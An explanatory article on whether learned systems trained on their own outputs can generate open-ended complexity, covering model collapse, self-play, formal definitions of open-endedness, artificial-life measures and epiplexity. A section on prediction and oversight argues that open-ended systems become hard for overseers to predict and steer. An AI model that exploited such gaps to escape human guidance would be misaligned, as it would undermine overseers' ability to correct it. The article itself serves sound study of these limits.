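# Can AI systems trained and deployed on their own outputs produce open-ended complexity?

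## What it means for a learned system to feed on its own output

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known kind is the large language model, the program behind chatbots and coding assistants. For most of the history of these models, people supplied the examples. Developers now also train models on text written by earlier models, let models set exercises for themselves, and give models part of the work of building their successors.

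A learned system feeds on its own output when what it produces in one round becomes part of its input in the next. This process is a loop, and each round is a generation. Most loops in practice also take in something from outside, such as fresh human text or test results. A loop that receives nothing from outside after it starts is closed. An artifact is anything a loop produces that an observer can examine, such as a text, a program or a new model. Researchers disagree about whether loops can keep producing new and more complex artifacts without limit, or whether they settle, degrade or stall.

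### Repetition in symbols

A loop can be written as x(t+1) = F(x(t)), where x(t) is the state of the system at generation t and F is everything that happens in one generation. The state can be a single number and F a formula. The state can also be a language model, in which case F consists of generating text with the model, filtering the text, and training the next model on what remains.

Even a one-line F can behave in very different ways. *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics* (May, 1976) studies a rule for insect populations, N(t+1) = N(t)(a − bN(t)), where a sets the breeding rate and b sets the effect of crowding. Without crowding (b = 0) and with a above 1, the population grows forever. With crowding, a change of units turns the rule into X(t+1) = aX(t)(1 − X(t)), with X between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends on a.

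| Rule | First values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2X | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | runaway growth |
| 2X(1 − X) | 0.1, 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486, 0.4996 | fixed point at 0.5 |
| 3.2X(1 − X) | 0.5, 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995, 0.5129, 0.7995 | cycle between two values |
| 3.9X(1 − X) | 0.2, 0.624, 0.915, 0.303, 0.824, 0.566, 0.958, 0.156 | irregular |

A fixed point is a value that F leaves unchanged, here 1 − 1/a. Whether the loop stays there depends on the slope of F at that point, which is 2 − a. A small error e becomes roughly (2 − a)e one generation later. At a = 2, errors vanish almost at once. At a = 3.2, the slope is −1.2, so a small error changes sign and grows by about a fifth each generation, until the loop alternates between two values, one on each side of the fixed point. As a rises further, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length, and beyond about 3.57 some starting values produce a sequence that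 never repeats.

Whether a sequence settles at a fixed point or stays irregular does not show whether the process succeeded. For example, take the rule that replaces x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and settles at the square root of 2, which is the value it is meant to compute. The irregular sequence in the table stays between 0 and 1 forever without building anything.

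The same notation works for text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models paraphrase a passage, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The wording fell into a cycle of length two, with each version resembling the one two steps back. On a scale where 1 means exact repetition every second round, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B 0.60. Switching among prompts or models did not break the pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute this to paraphrasing being reversible, since the original is itself a good paraphrase of its paraphrase. Their set-up probably contributed, because at each round they kept the candidate that the model rated most probable. The models are also now old. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such loops either contract or keep exploring depending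 on how the prompt is worded, which means the prompt is part of F.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software generates text by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

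A sample is one output drawn this way, and a second request may produce a different one. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular phrase, a set of 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. This hardly matters to a single user, but it matters a good deal when the samples become the next model's training data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes model development as a series of stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if p was one half and 3 bits if it was one eighth. It depends only on how well the predictions match the training text, so a false sentence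 in the text counts as much as a true one. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it treats an instruction as text to continue.

In supervised finetuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then improves the quality of the answers. In its classic form, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization, which *Large Language Models* (2026) also covers, skips the second model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

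Classic preference training is one use of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that tests the answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares the method to a sculptor, since it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one the model never makes. The training is already a loop because the model learns from its own attempts.

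Developers track this with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks that yield a score. The score is only an indirect measure of ability. For instance, if the test questions have leaked into the training data, the score rises even though the system's ability may not have improved.

### Four places where output comes back

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether the change is to the model's weights or to the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control software around the model. Another useful distinction is where the output re-enters the system, which can happen in four main places.

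The most direct way for a learned system to feed on its own output is through its training data. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, trained small language models entirely on model-written text. Models turned passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller collections into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. With far less training text than Qwen3-0.6B, an open model of similar size, the trained models came within 0.7 points of it on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 points on multiple-choice ones. They did worse on benchmarks that rewarded broad knowledge of the web. The experiment covers one generation, and the loop is not closed, because the facts came from Wikipedia and a stronger model supplied the example answers. When the researchers only prompted one large model with rotating instructions, its questions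 narrowed to a few phrasings and formats, so they kept the questions varied by randomly choosing the type, difficulty, language and other features.

Larger projects mix web text with synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a data supplier generating over 8 trillion tokens for a family of models, mostly by rephrasing web pages. The largest of those models trained on 17 trillion tokens, counting both kinds of text.

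A system's output can also become its training tasks. One role, the proposer, invents problems and another, the solver, attempts them; a single model can fill both. This is a form of self-play, in which a system supplies its own opponents or tasks. *Programming with Data* (2026) lists Absolute Zero and R-Zero among current methods inspired by self-play, and expresses doubt that any of them can reliably teach specialist knowledge without grounding in an authoritative source.

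In a third route, the system's output changes the program or procedure that does the improving. On a small scale, an agent (a model that uses tools and acts with little supervision) edits its own code, prompts or workflow and keeps the edits that raise a benchmark score. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that this depends on feedback that takes few resources to obtain, whereas testing one change to how a model is trained can take a whole training run. On a large scale, a company uses its model to help develop its models. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

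In the last route, a model affects later training through its use in the world. Developers collect feedback from users after release and update the system accordingly. People also publish what models write, and web scrapers may later collect it for training. *It's All Training* notes that some site owners have responded to AI developers' scraping by trying to keep their pages out of training sets. Earlier models have thus changed what later ones can learn from. This loop is the hardest to study because nobody controls F.

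### More complicated, more capable, without end

Arguments about loops often conflate three claims, none of which implies the others: that the artifacts get more complicated, that the system gets more capable, and that the process goes on without end.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with coding agents, distinguishes complication from capability. It gave agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages, 196 stages in all. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and must extend the code it wrote before. This is a loop with outside input, y(i) = F(x(i), y(i−1)), where y is the code and x the specification. To measure complication, the researchers gave every function a mass equal to the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. They then computed the share of total mass in functions with more than 10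 paths. For example, if a program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines (mass 120) and two functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each (mass 20 each), that share is 120/160, or 75%.

That share rose over the course of 77% of runs, and redundant code increased in 75.5%. The rate at which the code passed the basic tests for each stage fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Later stages may be harder, so this fall does not prove that the tangled code caused more failures. Still, the programs became more complicated without becoming better. The agents' code had twice as much of its mass in overgrown functions as the code in 473 human-written projects. Telling the agents to write clean code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. The agents tested go up to GPT 5.5 and are no longer the strongest, so the pass rates are out of date.

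A system can become more capable without its output becoming more complex, and then stop improving. The square-root rule gets more accurate at every step, but its output is always a single number, and after a few steps there is no accuracy left to gain. The same is true of a program that learns noughts and crosses, which reaches perfect play and then can't improve.

Researchers call a process open-ended, roughly, when its artifacts stay both novel and learnable to a given observer. Running forever is not enough. A counter never repeats, but nobody would call it creative. The irregular rule in the table can also run indefinitely, but its output looks like noise to someone who does not know the formula.

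### Two expectations

Some writers have expected feedback loops to produce runaway improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", and the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later built on the idea. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) identifies a premise these accounts share, which is that improvement has to feed back into the process that produces it, so a machine that only produces more of the same does not qualify. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes repeated optimization from recursive improvement, in which gains strengthen the capacity to make further gains.

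Suppose every generation adds something to a system's ability, and each gain is r times the one before. With r = 1.2, the gains run 1, 1.2, 1.44, and the total grows without limit. With r = 0.5, they run 1, 0.5, 0.25, and the total never reaches 2, even though the system improves at every generation. This is a simplification, since no real loop has a constant r and ability is not a single number, but much of the disagreement is about whether one improvement makes the next easier or harder to find.

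Zenil and colleagues give the core argument for the opposite expectation, that such loops stagnate or degrade. If a model trains only to reproduce its predecessor's output, a perfect copy changes nothing, and an imperfect one changes without anything steering it towards improvement. Because finite samples miss rare cases, each copy may also lose a little information. Model collapse, the loss of accuracy and diversity over generations of such training, can begin this way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models asked to refine their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds. Zenil and colleagues expect different behaviour, however, where experiments, proof checkers or other outside tests can show that the model is wrong.

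A system that learns from its own output can improve and then collapse within a single run. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learned competitive programming from its own attempts. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, but fell to nearly zero by step 200. The set of problems and the training objective stayed the same throughout.

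## How open-endedness is defined and measured

Whether a loop keeps producing new things depends partly on what counts as new. The concept of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software. For decades, definitions of open-endedness were either informal or specific to evolution. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that applies to any system whose outputs someone can observe. Later papers that adopt it include *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to cooperate, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025).

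### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and an observer (a person or a program) keeps a model that predicts future artifacts from those seen so far. The loss l(t, T) measures how badly the observer predicts artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. If the observer assigns probability p to artifact T, the loss can be −log₂ p, the penalty used in pretraining. E[l(t, T)] is the loss averaged over the system's randomness.

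The system is open-ended to that observer if two conditions hold:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[l(t, T′)] > E[l(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[l(t′, T)] < E[l(t, T)].

A sequence of artifacts is novel if, at whatever point the observer stops learning, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer finds even less predictable. The sequence is learnable if the observer's prediction of a given artifact always improves as the observer sees more of what came before it.

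Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student reading a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would make the later ones easier to predict. The learnability condition is strict, since it fails if even one paper doesn't help the student predict some later paper. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version that allows a longer history to fail to help with some small probability δ.

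### Processes that pass and fail

The conditions are easiest to test on sequences of numbers, with the squared error of the prediction as the loss.

| Process | Expected loss | Novel | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV showing fixed random noise | 1 + 1/t | no | yes |
| TV switching between unrelated, ever noisier channels | T | yes | no |
| Random walk | T − t | yes | yes |
| Random walk pulled back towards its average | 1 − exp(−(T − t)) | yes | yes |

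The example of the two televisions comes from Hughes and colleagues. Suppose the brightness of one dot on the noisy screen has a variance of 1. An observer who predicts the average of the t frames seen so far has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/t, which falls towards 1 as the observer sees more frames. This error is the same for every future frame, however far ahead it is, so the noisy screen does not meet the novelty condition.

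The other television switches to a new, unrelated channel with every artifact. Seeing earlier channels does not help an observer predict the next one, so the television is not learnable. It counts as novel only if the channels also become harder to predict, such as when channel T has a variance of T.

The loss T − t passes both tests because it rises with T and falls as t grows. After 10 artifacts, the loss is 10 for artifact 20 and 20 for artifact 30. After 15 artifacts, the loss for artifact 20 falls to 5. A random walk has exactly this loss, so it counts as open-ended under the definition even though it only drifts. Each number in the walk is the previous one plus a random step with mean zero and variance 1, so the best prediction is the last number seen, and the expected squared error grows by 1 with each step ahead.

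The loss 1 − exp(−(T − t)) also passes, because a less predictable artifact always lies ahead. But the added novelty shrinks towards zero, with losses of 0.632, 0.865, 0.950 and 0.993 at 1, 2, 3 and 5 steps ahead. A sequence has this loss if each value is about 0.607 times the previous one plus a random step that keeps the overall variance at 1. Daily temperatures, which nobody would call inventive, depart from their seasonal average in roughly this way.

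The definition depends only on which of two losses is larger, not on the size of the difference. A system can therefore count as open-ended even if its discoveries dwindle to almost nothing, just like a system whose discoveries do not shrink. For example, replacing every loss l with −ln(1 − l) turns 1 − exp(−(T − t)) into T − t, but it preserves which loss is larger and so does not change the classification.

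Hughes and colleagues partly address the random walk by suggesting that in practice it may help to subtract from the loss an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from pure chance. Once an observer understands a random walk, only chance makes it uncertain, so after the subtraction the walk no longer counts as open-ended. But this correction isn't part of their definition, and it requires someone to separate chance from the observer's ignorance, which is hard for anything more complicated than a random walk. They also let the observer's loss function determine which features of an artifact are interesting.

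In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, so they measure useful information instead. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, without knowing in advance which actions yield high rewards. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the minimum information about the environment needed to choose actions that yield that reward on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

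Most textbook bandit problems fail this test. With ten actions, specifying the best one takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, however much else there is to learn. With infinitely many actions whose average rewards are independent of each other, the average bit-equivalent after T rounds is at most log₂ T, which is only about 20 bits after a million rounds.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes. It has infinitely many switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about one in six is worth turning on. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. An agent that considers only the first M switches can never use more than M bits. A standard method that considers all the switches at once turns on far too many switches with negative values. An agent that gradually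 widens the set it considers keeps learning at a steady rate.

In a variant where each reward is either 0 or 1, the average reward can never exceed 1, but the information needed to approach that limit still grows steadily. The bit-equivalent thus provides the scale that Hughes and colleagues' definition lacks. It is narrower than their definition, covering only bandits so far, and the successful agent needs its designer to supply a schedule for widening the set.

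### Observers and time horizons

The same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but cannot learn from them, an engineering student can learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. The observer's memory also matters. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will at some point forget the definition of a derivative and find the article on the chain rule harder. Learnability then fails, although the articles are the same. Observers may choose what to care about, but they have to fix the loss before they know the system. Otherwise they could ignore its artifacts and score their own inventions.

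No finite record can establish novelty in the full sense, because the condition requires that further novelty always follow. A long pause does not refute it either, because novelty could resume. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every τ.

Hughes and colleagues use AdA, an agent that Bauer and colleagues described in 2023, as their example of a finite horizon. AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion variants of a few kinds of game, and the training favoured the tasks from which it could learn most. The artifacts are copies of the agent saved during training, and the observer is a person trying to predict what each copy will be able to do. The agent gradually acquired skills for a widening range of tasks it had not trained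 on, but novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. They judge that with ten times the computing power AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended.

### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues use the definition to argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. They reason that people and societies accumulate knowledge through invention without a fixed end, so a system that surpasses them must do the same. A model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot, because an observer who has learned to model that dataset will eventually find nothing new in the output. Collecting a sufficient dataset in advance is also impractical, because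 records of how ideas developed are incomplete and novelty depends on what the observer has already seen. The system must instead propose ideas, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do.

The claim about fixed datasets is the better supported part, but it applies to fewer systems than it may seem to, because it doesn't cover loops with outside input. Hughes and colleagues themselves note that developers retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions. A model can also combine ideas from its prompt in new ways if something external checks the results.

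The step from "superhuman" to "open-ended" is weaker. A system could reach superhuman performance on a long but finite list of tasks and then stop. Hughes and colleagues accept similar reasoning elsewhere in the paper, where they say that an algorithm built to pass the Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) need not produce anything novel once it has passed. Under their definition, a superhuman system is also not open-ended to people if it is so advanced that they can no longer learn from its artifacts. The argument is more convincing as a claim about which superhuman systems would be useful to people than as a claim about all possible ones.

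### Definitions and measures from artificial life

A year earlier, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) gave a looser definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call a process open-ended to an observer if, at any time, it will still produce something new to that observer. A counter qualifies if the observer regards every number as new. It fails Hughes and colleagues' test, because an observer who grasps the rule can predict all later numbers perfectly. A laboratory that made one equally surprising discovery a year forever would also meet the looser definition. Hughes and colleagues' test seems too strict in this case, because the laboratory would fail it if the discoveries were unrelated, since none would be less predictable than the last.

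Other researchers have asked what keeps a process going. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
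4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit their size and complexity.

They leave open whether the four conditions are enough. They deliberately leave out ranking individuals by fitness, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others. The conditions concern evolution, but they fit the two limits on AdA quite well. Its designers had fixed the space of tasks, so new skills could not create new kinds of task, and its network could not grow.

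Soros and Stanley tested one proposed requirement for open-endedness, that new individuals create opportunities for others, in a simulated world called Chromaria. Coloured creatures look for a place that matches their colouring. Those that find one reproduce and stay there, and their colours become part of the landscape where others can settle. In the control version, creatures could not sense each other. The researchers ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions a run. The creatures' paths varied more in the normal version, with an average variance in position of 1,273 against 380 in one world and 1,579 against 625 in the other. Varied movement is a limited proxy for open-endedness, and the normal runs in one of the worlds tended to end in similar ring patterns. The result supports the requirement in Chromaria but does not show that it applies to every open-ended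 system.

Artificial life researchers have measured open-endedness mainly with evolutionary activity statistics, which Bedau and Packard introduced in 1992. These statistics are based on how long each component of a system, such as a gene, has persisted. If three genes have existed for 100, 40 and 10 generations, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 150 and the mean activity is 50. Another statistic, new activity, tracks components that have recently become established. Since some components persist by luck, researchers compare the system with a "shadow" copy in which selection is random.

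In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used these statistics to sort systems into classes with absent, bounded or unbounded adaptive activity. They argued that the fossil record showed unbounded activity and that no known artificial system did. A year later, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that reached the unbounded class but were so unimpressive that he concluded the test was missing something. Soros and Stanley point to a possible reason, which is that the statistics treat a gene as useful if selection has not removed it, an assumption other researchers dispute.

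More recent work combines several signs. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers largely agree that the signs of open-ended evolution are continuing adaptive novelty and continuing growth of complexity, but agree less about its causes. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of artificial societies of language-model agents, shows why novelty alone is not an adequate measure. The researchers scored the complexity of the agents' artifacts using vocabulary, sentence structure, compressibility and how improbable the text was under a language model. Two conditions, Abundance and Artifact Cost, had relatively high rates of novelty but complexity scores of only 0.63 and 0.60. The Creative condition scored 0.73 with a modest share of highly novel artifacts. The researchers also traced which artifacts descended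 from which, and concluded that the extra novelty was mostly noise that later artifacts did not build on. The complexity score is also an imperfect measure, because gibberish is improbable under a language model too.

### Whether any measure can keep up

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, argue that quantifying open-endedness misses the point. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside the current model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure built on that model. For example, a count of distinct genes would miss a new form of inheritance that does not use genes. Stepney and Hickinbotham examined eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which parasites and their hosts evolve against each other. They began with general measures and then had to devise specific ones for the innovations they found. They recommend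 studying the mechanisms that produce open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) agrees with them and notes that some measures in the well-known MODES toolkit make sense only for the simulator Avida.

Hughes and colleagues reply that quantification is possible because the observer learns. When the system changes, the observer updates its model and takes the change into account in its next prediction. This answers part of the objection, but the loss function has to stay fixed, so the observer will not record a change in a feature the loss function ignores, however well it learns. An observer who judges Go programs only by how often they win will not notice if a program starts doing something other than playing Go. Stepney and Hickinbotham's own method suggests a compromise of measuring anyway and expecting to replace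 the measures.

### Prediction and oversight

Under the novelty condition, a system is open-ended to its overseers only if they cannot now fully predict its later artifacts. If they could predict all of them perfectly, every loss would be at its minimum and no artifact could be less predictable than another. The overseers of an open-ended system therefore face some uncertainty about its later artifacts, and a safety test of today's artifacts does not establish what those will be like.

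This loss of predictability covers only the features that the observer tracks. Engineers who cannot predict a system's next aircraft design may still be sure that it will stay below a weight limit. Overseers would presumably like novelty in useful features but not in harmful ones. To get this, they would have to identify the harmful features in advance, and Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument gives some reason to doubt that they can.

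One reply is that overseers can still guide a system if it is learnable. If their loss in predicting artifact T after seeing t artifacts is T − t, their loss on artifact 100 falls from 100 at the start to 10 after they have seen 90 artifacts, and to 1 just before it appears. If they can pause the system between artifacts, they can steer it step by step without predicting its whole path.

Learnability guarantees that predictions improve, but they may still be poor just before an artifact appears. For example, the loss T(T − t) satisfies both conditions, but it equals T one step before artifact T, so even the next artifact becomes harder to predict as the system advances. For people to guide the system step by step, the surprise remaining just before each artifact must also stay small enough for them to handle, and they must have enough time to study each one.

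Hughes and colleagues also regard guiding open-ended systems as an unsolved problem. These systems often have no clear objective that a developer could adjust, and their artifacts may become too complex for people to judge. The researchers suggest designing systems that explain their discoveries and alert people to unexpected, important artifacts. They also warn that novelty and learnability do not guarantee thorough exploration. For example, amateurs can learn simple strategies that beat versions of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing itself.

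## Whether computation alone can create something new to learn

A closed loop's starting state and rule, plus chance if it uses random numbers, determine everything it will ever produce. Such a loop may still give an observer something new to learn, because real observers need time to compute. Two theorems of information theory seem to rule this out. Both are correct, but they don't account for how long a computation takes.

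### What the two inequalities rule out

The data processing inequality limits what data can reveal about the world. Let W be an unknown fact, X the data that someone has collected about it, and Y anything computed from X without consulting W again. Then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss and X is the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time. The uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit before the report and 0.469 bits after it, so I(X;W) is 0.531 bits. A program can translate the report or write a thousand articles based on it, but someone who reads all the program's output learns at most 0.531 bits about the toss.

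In a closed training loop, X is the original training text and Y is any later model, or anything that model writes. If the text contains no information about a compound's boiling point, no number of generations will supply it. The inequality stops applying once the loop draws on W again, for instance by measuring the boiling point, because Y then depends on more than X. The inequality is also little help with questions that have only one possible answer. The answer to whether 1,000,003 is prime has zero entropy because chance plays no part in it, yet most people would have to do some work to find out that the number is prime.

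Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects and does not need probabilities. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A million digits of π have a low complexity because a short program can compute them, whereas a million coin tosses almost always need a program about a million bits long. The counterpart of the data processing inequality is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

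Here f is any procedure a computer can carry out, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for it, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The proof is to join a program that prints x to a program for f. The combined program prints f(x), and c accounts for the length of the code that joins them.

In a deterministic loop, f can be "apply F to the starting state t times". Describing f then takes the program for F plus the number t. A million is a 20-bit number, so a million generations add only about 20 bits, plus a small overhead, to the complexity of the starting state and the rule. A closed program therefore cannot turn a short description into an output that has no short description. This limit also applies to language models. They draw their tokens at random, but in practice the software uses a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed formula that expands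 a short starting value (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random.

### Information for an observer who is short of time

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply that both results assume an observer with unlimited computing power, because K(x) counts only a program's length and ignores its running time. They point to AlphaZero, which learned chess as well as Go by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains little information beyond the rules and the algorithm. But someone without the computing power to repeat the training could still learn a lot about chess from the network.

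Their alternative gives the observer a time limit T. Consider every program P that runs within that limit and assigns a probability to each possible dataset X. The observer can describe the data by first giving the program and then giving whatever the program fails to predict, which takes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] bits on average, where |P| is the program's length. Let P* be the program that makes this total smallest. Then

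- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program.
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that remains unpredictable.

Suppose that a dataset has a million bits and that an observer has time to run any of three programs.

| Program | Length in bits | Unpredicted bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Contains the main patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
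| Also contains rare patterns | 300,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 |

The program with the main patterns gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. If the data were real coin tosses, the 100-bit program would give the smallest total, and there would be almost no structure to learn. More computing power can also lower the epiplexity. If a 1,000-bit program could regenerate the whole dataset exactly, an observer with enough time to run it would measure an epiplexity of at most 1,000 bits and an entropy of about zero.

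Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create one kind of information, noise. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits into n bits has a Shannon entropy of only k. But for any observer with a reasonable running time, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n, and its epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

The proofs about structure are much weaker. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guarantees only very slow growth, and the proof does not construct an example. Finzi and colleagues also think that an output's epiplexity can probably exceed the length of the program that generated it by an arbitrarily large amount, but they do not prove this. The evidence that computation creates structure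 therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### Epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. Simply counting a network's weights would overstate what it has learned, especially if the network is large and the dataset small. The simpler of two methods uses the loss curve instead. The network trains on fresh data, one batch at a time, and the researchers record the loss on each batch just before the network learns from it. They then subtract the final loss from every recorded loss and add up the differences:

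S ≈ Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final)

This is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If a network's loss falls from 100 bits per batch to 50, by one bit each time, the differences from the final loss are 50, 49, 48 and so on, which add up to 1,275 bits. If the data has a simple pattern and the loss drops from 100 to 0 after one batch, the sum is only 100 bits. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the sum is 0.

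The loss-curve estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another, so it may err in either direction. A stricter method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

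### Three rules and 48 steps

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and all cells update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by writing the outputs for 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000 in that order and reading the result as a binary number. Rule 54 is 00110110, so only the patterns 101, 100, 010 and 001 produce a 1.

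Suppose rule 54 starts from a row with a single 1 in the middle. The cell to the left of the middle has the pattern 001 and becomes 1. The middle cell has 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. All other cells have 000 and stay 0, so the next row contains three 1s. One step later, the middle cell has 111 and becomes 0. The table shows four steps of three rules on a ring of 11 cells, where the last cell is next to the first.

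| Step | Rule 15 | Rule 30 | Rule 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000100000 | 00000100000 | 00000100000 |
| 1 | 11111101111 | 00001110000 | 00001110000 |
| 2 | 00000001000 | 00011001000 | 00010001000 |
| 3 | 11111111011 | 00110111100 | 00111011100 |
| 4 | 00000000010 | 01100100010 | 01000100010 |

Finzi and colleagues ran each rule on a row of 64 cells. They started from a random row and ran 1,000 steps to get past the initial disorder, then trained small language models to predict the row 48 steps later from the resulting row. They measured epiplexity and entropy for 100 million tokens of these final rows.

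Rule 15 gave the models almost nothing to learn. It sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so the final row is just the first row moved 48 places around the ring. The models learned this shift quickly.

The models' loss did not improve at all on rule 30, so the entropy was as high as it could be and the epiplexity was negligible. Under this rule, each cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The rule is deterministic, so a short program with time to run the 48 steps would predict every cell. But after 48 steps, a cell can depend on every cell in the original row, and no known shortcut avoids working through the steps. In a separate test with only 8 steps, models did learn to predict the result as well as is theoretically possible.

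With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models received more computing power. This rule produces patterns that travel along the row and interact when they meet. A model that learns the patterns and the outcomes of their collisions can predict much of the final row without computing every step, although some of it stays unpredictable. The result was high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

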